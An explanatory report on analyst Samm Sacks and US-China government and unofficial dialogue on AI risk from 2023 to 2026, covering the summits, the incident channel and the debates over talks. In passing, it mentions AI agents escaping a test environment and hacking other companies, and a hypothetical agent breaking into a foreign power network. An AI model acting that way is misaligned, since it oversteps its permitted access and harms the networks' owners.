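# Samm Sacks on US-China dialogue about AI

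## Who Samm Sacks is, and what the two governments have agreed since 2023

Samm Sacks is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. She has worked in the field for more than fifteen years, first around the US national security agencies and later for companies, think tanks and universities. She studies the technology rivalry between the United States and China, including, in recent years, whether the two governments can usefully discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Her remarks on such talks are often brief, and they are hard to follow without knowing what the governments have done since they took up the subject in 2023. She is a different person from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who has commented on the same talks.

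### Career

Sacks studied Chinese literature at Brown University and international relations at Yale, and went to Beijing as a Fulbright scholar. She then worked as an analyst and Chinese linguist with the US intelligence community, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy where she has been a senior editor. USCC's *Samm Sacks*, an early biography from the congressional commission that reviews relations with China, lists the Office of the Secretary of Defense among her employers, along with the contractors Booz Allen Hamilton and Defense Group Inc., where she advised government agencies and very large companies on Chinese science and technology. She next led analysis of China's technology sector at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. For Siemens, she also started an industrial cybersecurity business in Asia that dealt with energy companies in Japan,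 South Korea and China.

After Siemens, she joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where she led a project on how China governs data, privacy and its technology companies, according to FPRI's *Samm Sacks*. She later became a senior fellow at both New America, another Washington think tank, and Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. In September 2026, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), described her as a senior fellow at an institute for US-China affairs in the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. The story doesn't mention Yale or New America, so she may have moved or may hold all three posts.

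Much of her writing is about data. In November 2023 she criticised the US trade representative for dropping support for rules protecting cross-border data flows. She argued, according to ITIF's *Samm Sacks*, that other countries would take this as permission to discriminate against American firms, and that China would gain. She has also been writing a book for the University of Chicago Press on data and trust between strategic rivals, at one time under the working title *Data and Great Power Competition*, according to Podbean. The American Academy in Berlin, where she lectured in spring 2025, described the book as in progress. It is unclear whether it has since been published.

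### Three kinds of talks, and one Chinese word

As well as commenting on talks, Sacks convenes the U.S.-China Women's Tech Summit, a private discussion series on topics including AI, export controls and biotechnology. Diplomats name the different types of meeting according to who takes part.

Track I means official talks between governments. The participants can commit their governments, but they have to follow instructions and take into account every other dispute between the two countries. Track II means unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and company experts, who can try out ideas and quickly drop them but cannot promise anything on a government's behalf. Track 1.5 talks bring outside experts together with serving officials, who often attend in a private capacity. The Yale center has been involved in unofficial talks. The rest of this section covers only Track I.

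Officials in the two countries also lack a shared word for their subject. In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing serious harm from AI, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, while "security" suggests protection against an adversary. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reprinted the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the 2024 talks in Geneva with a translation. The account uses *anquan* both in saying that AI should be "beneficial, safe, and fair" and in the job title of an American official who handles "national security".

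A Chinese official who proposes cooperation on AI *anquan* could mean tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, the protection of Chinese networks and data, or both. A translator has to choose an English word, and an American who reads "safety" may prepare for a narrower conversation than the official proposed.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The official record starts on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. Chinese officials usually call this the San Francisco meeting. The White House's published summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), has one sentence on AI, in which the two leaders agree that their governments should discuss the dangers of advanced AI and how to make the technology safer.

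That was a commitment to talk, with no date, agenda or responsible agency. The leaders agreed to more on other subjects, setting up a working group on illicit drugs and reviving several named military channels, including telephone calls between theater commanders. Biden also told Xi that the United States would keep preventing the use of advanced American technology against its national security. In practice this meant keeping export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those controls have been a background issue at every AI meeting since.

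The promised talks took place six months later, on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent people. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's central office for foreign affairs.

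The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese ministry called it in-depth, professional and constructive. Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. But both readouts also included complaints. The Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without giving examples. Geopolitechs takes this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights, which is a reasonable guess. The Chinese had protested against American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan put it in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*.

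The delegations also differed over who should write the rules. China wanted the United Nations in the leading role and a widely accepted global framework of standards. The American readout mentions only building "global consensus". Neither readout mentions a joint statement, a project or a date for a second meeting. The Americans affirmed that lines of communication on AI risk should stay open, and the Chinese ministry said both sides had recommitted to what their leaders agreed in California.

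The usual explanation for why so little came of the talks is that the two governments sent different kinds of people to discuss different things. According to Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer co-directs the China AI program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He thinks the United States was right to refuse to trade chips for safety promises in 2024 and should refuse again.

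The Chinese side did protest against American restrictions after the meeting, which fits this account. The lists of participants fit it less well. Four of the six Chinese bodies in Geneva deal with technology, industry or economic planning, and one of these, the Cyberspace Administration, regulates AI services inside China. Both leaders of the American delegation held national security or diplomatic posts. The Commerce Department housed the US government's new AI safety institute, but also the bureau that enforces the export controls. Neither readout names anyone below the heads of delegation, so outsiders can't count the technical specialists on each side.

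Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that a regional department of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva, with the technical ministries in support. It compares the arrangement to earlier climate talks, which Chinese officials treated partly as a technical exchange and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. The Americans treated Geneva as a specialised channel for managing risk. Who led the Chinese side mattered because officials who come to steady a relationship will naturally raise whatever is hurting it most, which for China in 2024 was chips.

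One concrete commitment followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced afterwards that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed in formal language that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

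The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves open how far AI may help with related work, such as detecting a launch or sorting intelligence for a commander. It is also not a treaty with inspections. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, one of the Chinese scholars who want to build on it, has said that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two countries need agreed red lines and more detailed controls. It is unclear how much the May talks in Geneva contributed to the statement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with producing it, but neither readout of the talks mentions nuclear weapons.

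### Two years of silence, then three summits

After Geneva the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and his administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue. The two sides negotiated over chips and computing power instead.

In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for a revival of the Track I dialogue. A month later, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. American interest in restarting talks seems to have come from advances in AI. That spring, the newest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time, were finding software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Officials mentioned Anthropic's Claude Mythos most often. US Treasury Secretary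 Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use such systems against American banks at scale. Singer argued that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same, which gave both governments a reason to worry about criminals and terrorists getting hold of them.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Bessent named talks on AI "protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, and said they were meant to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models from non-state actors. But Trump told Fox News that although the two leaders had talked about guardrails, these were hard to combine with competition: "It does not really work that way too much." He also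 said the United States was leading "by a lot" and was going to win.

This talk of AI development as a contest that one side must win is often called the race framing. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued just before the summit that it feeds mistrust and weakens the incentive to be careful. She also considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises, and a way for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed incident reporting, but warned that China would not accept a risk framework that the Americans had defined alone.

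Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On Sunday 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for a round of economic negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a brief report from the state news agency Xinhua, includes only one sentence on AI and no details of what the officials discussed. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

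In Geneva in 2024, diplomats and national security officials met for a day to discuss only AI. In New York, trade and finance officials led the delegations, and AI shared the agenda with tariffs. This brings AI closer to people with real power over economic policy. It may also make AI harder to separate from the bargaining over chips, though nothing public shows that the negotiators linked the two that day.

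Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published commitments on AI. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange in the autumn. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), which reposts a Manila Times story, lists these alongside Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on some goods and two pandas for an American zoo. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

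The two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost line for line but use different names for the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun to call the technology super intelligence instead. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability. Read literally, the American text would cover only systems of that kind, while the Chinese text would cover all AI. The White House appears to have meant AI in general, but the ambiguity is a problem in an agreement to report "SI incidents", because it leaves unclear which incidents count. The timing also differs slightly, since the American text promised the next exchange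 "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) placed it in November.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the channel would let either government promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He also expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject.

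As of 17 November, the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what a government should do after receiving a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He argues that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test that went wrong. The channel would help only if the Americans already considered such an event worth reporting and the Chinese had some reason to believe them.

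Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that negotiators had discussed making AI cooperation one of the results. Accounts of the outcome differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before they met. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the leaders warm towards each other but the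 disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

A single report from a financial news aggregator is weak evidence that the two governments agreed on guardrails, and they may well have only discussed them. The two September commitments, the dialogue and the incident channel, are much better supported because both governments put them in writing. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the November round of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether that round took place before the end of the month.

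## What Sacks thinks the two governments can agree on while they compete

Sacks has said more in public about how Americans talk about Chinese AI than about what the two governments should say to each other. The sources consulted contain no remarks by her on the Woodside summit, the Geneva talks or the Lima statement, but they don't include her congressional testimony or most of her older articles, where she may have discussed them. On 21 May 2025 she lectured in Berlin on China and AI. The American Academy in Berlin announced in *The United States, China, and the Future of AI and Global Innovation* (2025) that she would share her thoughts on relations between the two countries and on the global technology supply chain, but no transcript was found.

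Sacks's case for talking is spread across a few short statements, most of them from April to July 2026, and she hasn't set it out in the order used here. Roughly, she argues that the idea of a race with China benefits particular people in Washington and Silicon Valley and weakens the people in China who want safer AI. Those people matter because China is not a single actor with a single aim. Meanwhile, AI is creating practical problems that neither government has solved. The evidence is thinnest for the last step, from shared problems to something officials could agree on.

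### Who benefits from the race framing

On 3 April 2026, Sacks joined a panel at a Johns Hopkins conference in Washington. The moderator asked for a sentence or two on whether "rivalry" was the right word for US-China relations in technology. Sacks replied that rivalry "serves specific actors and specific interests", according to Kuo (2026) in *The China Debate We're Not Having*, which introduces the recording on his Sinica podcast.

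Around the start of May, she described an open secret in Washington for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She also wanted people to ask "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" The race framing appears even in the title of an older interview with her, *The Global Artificial Intelligence Race With Samm Sacks*.

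The Transformer article gives many examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Booz Allen Hamilton and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both former employers of Sacks, sponsored an early magazine article comparing the contest to the space race.

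Companies also make the same appeal for opposite policies. Anthropic has cited China in calling for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology. People who share a goal can disagree in good faith about how to reach it, but the pattern fits Sacks's suspicion that many of them started with the policy and added China later. The article's author is defending a thesis and also co-wrote the paper it is based on.

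A claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Arms manufacturers profited from the Cold War, but the Soviet missiles were real. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official on the Johns Hopkins panel, said rivalry was the right term whether or not it ought to be, apparently because both sides believe in it. Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI at the office of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, gave a better answer on the same panel. She said "rivalry" suggests that one country's loss is the other's gain, but it is unclear that the United States would be immune if AI destabilised China.

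Xu also doubted that the two countries are racing towards the same goal. Transformer supports her by pointing out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy never mentions AGI. That evidence was more persuasive in the spring than it is now, because in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the leading American systems on some tasks in Moonshot's own tests. But Sacks can argue for talks even if there is a race, because her case relies only on Xu's narrower point that some AI dangers would hurt both countries whichever of them is ahead.

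### Safety advocates in China

Sacks told Transformer that China is "a complex and pluralistic society with robust internal debate". If so, what Americans say can help or hurt one side of that debate. Her evidence comes from July 2025, when she was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference and the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At one meeting, a Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. An official in Beijing who wants to delay a product for more testing has to answer a colleague who says the Americans have just announced a race, just as American safety advocates are told that China is racing.

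The subject came up again a year later, when Sacks and Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, recorded a podcast in Beijing. The episode notes for Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) describe a feedback loop in which the more each government treats AI as a matter of national security, the fewer resources go to people working on trust and safety in either country. It's unclear from the notes which guest made the argument, though it matches Sacks's Shanghai story.

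One remark at one meeting is weak evidence, and a Chinese participant speaking in front of an American had some reason to blame Washington. Later events only partly fit the claim that American talk of a race silenced China's safety advocates. In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave his most extensive public statement on AI so far at the same conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it included his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. If the advocates had been silenced, one would expect China's top leaders to say less about this risk.

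In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group offers another explanation, one that gives more weight to what Chinese companies can build than to American documents. She argues that decision makers in Beijing saw the dangers of the most powerful systems as distant while Chinese models lagged, and began to take those dangers more seriously as the models caught up.

Both accounts could be partly right. Arcesati warns that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, and she isn't sure that China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. Chinese advocates may therefore have gotten some of their language into policy without getting the money or authority to do much with it.

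### The problems Sacks raises

Sacks's contribution to the DigiChina collection is the clearest guide to the problems she thinks governments need to work on. The conference's theme was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Sacks asked whether agents should have legal status, including liability for what they do. She asked whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal so that their safety can be monitored. She also asked whether agents from different countries would be able to work together, and what technical standards should apply when they do.

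She makes one link to her main field, data, when she says that agents strain the usual protections for personal information, such as consent, collecting no more than necessary, and using data only for the purpose it was collected for. An agent that books a holiday may need its user's email, calendar and bank details, and nobody can list in advance everything it will look at. Sacks doesn't say how American or Chinese restrictions on data affect the official AI talks.

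She presents all of these as open questions for governments and doesn't propose them as an agenda for Washington and Beijing. Each country could settle liability and robot identity numbers alone, but neither can set standards for both on how agents deal with each other across borders. Such standards would also be useful to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, because if an agent breaks into a foreign network, people will first want to know whose it is.

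According to the episode notes for the Beijing podcast, Sacks and Triolo discussed how China's safety specialists have moved on from bias and deepfakes to the more extreme dangers of loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also discussed which agency in each government is really responsible for AI safety, a question described in the notes as unanswered. This makes a dialogue harder to plan, since each side needs to know whom to send.

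According to the notes, the coming dialogue felt like "a last, best chance" because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The phrase is more urgent than anything in Sacks's DigiChina piece and may be Triolo's or Kuo's. It is unclear what she expected each government to bring to the talks.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

Former officials have given more specific answers. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, published a poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. He asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on AI safety or take part in Track II meetings on it. Each person scored every topic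 from 1 to 5 for both feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could make real progress, and value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments already had the Lima statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much of the internet runs. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

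Kimmel's text ranks the leading topics without giving a score for each. When he combined feasibility and value, four came out ahead:

- the risk that current or coming AI models will help someone make CBRN weapons or explosives
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Nuclear risk is the only one of the four that is also among the two topics the former officials thought more likely than not to succeed. The other three must owe their places to high scores for value, the optimism of the Track II group, or both. Kimmel recommends beginning with those three because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. That's reasonable, but the experienced negotiators in his poll gave each of the three no better than an even chance of success.

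The sample is also tiny. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 3 to 5 moves the average by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. The officials were all American, so the poll records only what some experienced Americans believe Beijing would discuss.

Sacks's topics overlap only partly with Kimmel's. The weapons risks she discussed with Triolo are close to the top of his list, but none of his four leading topics concerns standards, liability or data protection for agents, the subjects she chose when writing under her own name. They may differ because Kimmel asked about serious risks, while she was writing about a trade fair. Kimmel also wants the governments to talk directly about incidents they have seen, and his examples include agents that escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Her questions about agents could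 be raised in those talks.

### Chips for safety

Many American sceptics think Beijing comes to safety talks seeking a deal they call "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. They point to the talks in Geneva, where, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

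Singer's advice to refuse such a deal makes sense because the exchange would be lopsided. The United States can't recall chips once a Chinese company has installed them, but a promise to test models carefully is hard to check and could easily be dropped. Kimmel cites a precedent from 2015, when the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. That agreement depended on judging each side's intent, and neither trusted the other to do that.

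A government can refuse the trade and still talk. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical best practice, with no negotiation and with export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued in Townhall (2026) on the day Trump met Xi in Beijing that a shared threat can support narrow coordination without trust. He wrote that many of the Chinese officials he met understood this "even as they complained about export controls".

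Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, where the governments already discuss them. But the AI dialogue began within those talks, so the separation he wants is already hard to maintain.

It is unclear whether Sacks would accept a chips-for-safety deal. She spoke about export controls at a National Committee event on 21 July 2026, after the US government had imposed and then lifted such controls on Anthropic's two most capable models. According to the event notice, this was the first time the government had controlled a frontier model rather than the chips it runs on. No transcript of her remarks turned up.

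The podcast notes from the same month put Mythos at the top of China's list of grievances, probably because of American limits on who could use it. If that's right, Chinese negotiators might now want access to models, as well as chips, in return for promises about safety. MacCarthy and Schonander seem to have anticipated this, since they rule out bargaining over either.

### Talks that change nothing

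Other critics worry less about chips than about giving Beijing credit just for taking part in talks. Semafor reported after the May summit that some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire, and that opinion didn't divide neatly by party. In Kimmel's account of the argument, long negotiations suit a government that wants nothing to change, and either side may want talks mainly to fill out a summit document or to look responsible. The two governments can also agree on words they understand differently, such as *anquan*.

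The critics' doubts have ample precedent. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way when it is needed.

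Kimmel concedes most of this but replies that cooperation on some subjects still protects both countries, and that public support from the two leaders gives officials below them the political cover to do practical work. Sacks's view of China suggests a similar reply, though she hasn't made it explicitly. If Chinese safety advocates lose arguments at home when Washington declares a race, they might win a few when it agrees to talk about safety. This effect would be very hard to see from outside, though, and a sceptic could fairly ask how many years of unchanged conduct it would take to disprove it.

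### A negotiated slowdown

Some people who worry about AI want far more than an exchange of best practice. Kimmel describes Plan A, a proposal modeled on arms control under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of AI by 2029. The case for going this far starts from the claim, made in a July commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. If so, the two governments may have little best practice to exchange.

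The usual answer is that China would never agree. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America ought to slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. He complains that people who make this argument often admit they know little about China.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), challenges the claim that China won't cooperate. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. The paper collects statements by Chinese leaders and scholars in favour of cooperation, including Xiao Qian's call in April 2025 for the two countries to build trust and address "the existential risks of AI". But a year later, even Xiao preferred narrow steps to a sweeping agreement.

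Kimmel doubts that China would accept a pause. He argues that Beijing may see one as a covert way to contain China, and that it dislikes the openness arms control requires. He compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity before it will negotiate limits. Supporters of a slowdown could answer that China's reluctance should fade as its models catch up. But by then the Americans would have to give up a race that Trump says they are winning.

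The Carnegie commentary takes a middle position. It argues that agreeing on the same safety measures matters much less than each country improving its own. Diplomats would have little to do beyond staying in touch and sharing what they learn. This approach would not help if the labs in either country failed to find a solution in time.

Research for this report found no statement by Sacks for or against a slowdown. In her questions from Shanghai, she assumes that AI agents will spread and asks who should be liable for them and which standards they should follow. That puts her closer to people who want modest technical talks than to those who want a pause.

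## Unofficial dialogue and the Yale center's part in it

While the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk, scholars, former officials and company experts from both countries kept meeting. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve Track II dialogues on the subject between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Sacks often takes part in unofficial talks, and the Paul Tsai China Center at Yale, where she worked until recently, has organised some.

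### How a Track II dialogue works

In unofficial dialogues, one institution in each country usually acts as host, raises money and picks a delegation. Private foundations often pay. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The teams met in neutral countries.

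Governments sometimes fund unofficial dialogue too. In the mid-2000s, American officials knew little about how China thought about nuclear weapons and weren't discussing the subject with their Chinese counterparts. The US government therefore sponsored unofficial talks, and a Pentagon agency covered nearly the whole cost (Pacific Forum, 2024). Serving officials and officers attended in a private capacity, which made the talks a Track 1.5 dialogue.

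The hosts look for people who know the subject and whom officials at home listen to. The discussions are off the record so that delegates can suggest ideas without being quoted in the press. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop (2024) that Track II exists for candid discussions that governments might not be able to hold officially. He was about to leave for a Track II meeting in Thailand, held around the same time as the official talks in Geneva.

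Delegates often have to start by clarifying their terms. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in some of these exchanges, describes a striking difference in how the two sides understand "AI safety". Once delegates understand each other's terms, they can work out what would happen if both governments adopted a proposed rule. In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024), Karman Lucero of the Yale center uses the example of autonomous weapons. A president would personally approve a nuclear strike but not every use of a drone, so an agreement on principles would mean little until each side understood how the other's military would carry it out.

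Some groups publish joint recommendations at the end. Lucero writes that the main conclusions usually inform policymaking in both countries, though he doesn't describe how they reach policymakers. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials might want these recommendations because they rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study. They rely on outsiders to do that work, and can then use some of it or none of it.

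### The Yale dialogues and Sacks's part in them

Most public information about the Yale center's dialogues comes from staff biographies. Graham Webster, who now leads DigiChina at Stanford, was responsible for the center's Track II dialogues with China for five years. He then led its work on cyberspace and high technology, according to an event notice from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), a New York nonprofit that promotes exchange between the two countries. Lucero has organised several continuing Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI governance, which bring together scholars, company experts and policymakers, according to Yale Center Beijing. Neither biography gives dates, participants or results, so outsiders can't judge how useful the talks have been.

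Sacks's biography in the same event notice describes her as a frequent participant in Track II dialogues and exchanges with Chinese scholars on AI and data, but doesn't identify them. No record turned up of her leading, organising or joining any particular Yale dialogue. She had left the center by July 2026, when Kuo introduced her on Sinica as having been there "until recently". The National Committee's notice from that month lists only her non-resident fellowship at Johns Hopkins and her post at New America.

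Sacks also attended the U.S.-China People's Dialogue in Los Angeles from 16 to 19 November 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs it with a security studies center at Tsinghua. Its subject is contact between the two societies, and the guests included a banjo player and the film director Jiang Wen. The organisers had built earlier meetings around paired presentations. In 2025 they moved closer to a traditional Track II format, in which a few speakers opened each session with short comments and the 25 participants then talked, according to the National Committee's *U.S.-China People's Dialogue*.

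Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua had the session on AI. The organisers paired Sacks with Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to discuss "technological factors" in the US-China relationship. No transcript of their session turned up. Two months later at Davos, Zhao called for new official talks, but that may have had nothing to do with the session.

Among people at the Yale center, Lucero has made the fullest argument for unofficial AI talks. After the Geneva meeting, he wrote that politics would keep limiting official talks and that unofficial groups could do "most of the heavy lifting" on specific problems. He also wanted regulators from the two countries to meet more often. Sacks may well agree, but no statement by her about these proposals was found.

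### The Women's Tech Summit and the 2021 article

Sacks's published writing on unofficial dialogue dates from April 2021, when she wrote *Changing the Face of Sino-American Relations* for Project Syndicate with Anne-Marie Slaughter, the head of New America and a former director of policy planning at the State Department. Senior American and Chinese officials had just traded insults in public at a meeting in Alaska.

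Slaughter and Sacks wanted a much broader official dialogue, like the one the two governments last held in 2016, when delegations covered subjects from climate to counterterrorism. They noted that women would make up more than half of an American delegation chosen the same way in 2021. They also suggested separate official talks on cybersecurity and data privacy, again with mostly women on the American side. One official they named, Mieke Eoyang, sat on the Johns Hopkins panel with Sacks five years later.

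Slaughter and Sacks argued for including more women because a more diverse delegation could change the tone of the discussions, and because women "may be well suited" to building the personal relationships on which foreign policy depends. Their main example was Hillary Clinton, who as secretary of state formed a bond with the Chinese official Dai Bingguo, partly over their children and grandchildren. They credited this bond with helping the two countries through a diplomatic crisis. Since Dai is a man, the example is better evidence for the value of personal ties than for anything particular to women. Slaughter and Sacks partly allowed for this, writing that leaders should build such relationships regardless of gender and that replacing men with women would not by itself bring harmony.

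Slaughter and Sacks thought officials could build on ties formed in unofficial dialogues. During the Alaska meeting, women from the United States, China and Europe were discussing internet censorship on Zoom. Their group, which included officials, business leaders, investors and journalists, met regularly and off the record. In the version reprinted by Diplomatic Courier, Slaughter and Sacks conclude that these relationships "could prove very useful to governments."

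They don't name the group, but it is very probably the U.S.-China Women's Tech Summit, since the subjects they list nearly match the summit's. According to her DigiChina profile, Sacks convenes the series to promote women's ideas and leadership as well as dialogue. A biography from Competition Policy International connects it to her interest in feminist foreign policy. If some of the officials were still in office, the meetings were closer to Track 1.5 than Track II.

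The article is a limited guide to her views on AI diplomacy. In it she treats unofficial dialogue mainly as a way for people to get to know one another before their governments need them to. She doesn't say that dialogue groups should draft AI rules, and she doesn't discuss how they might test ideas about AI safety. A search found no later statement by her on how governments should use Track II.

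### What a published dialogue produced

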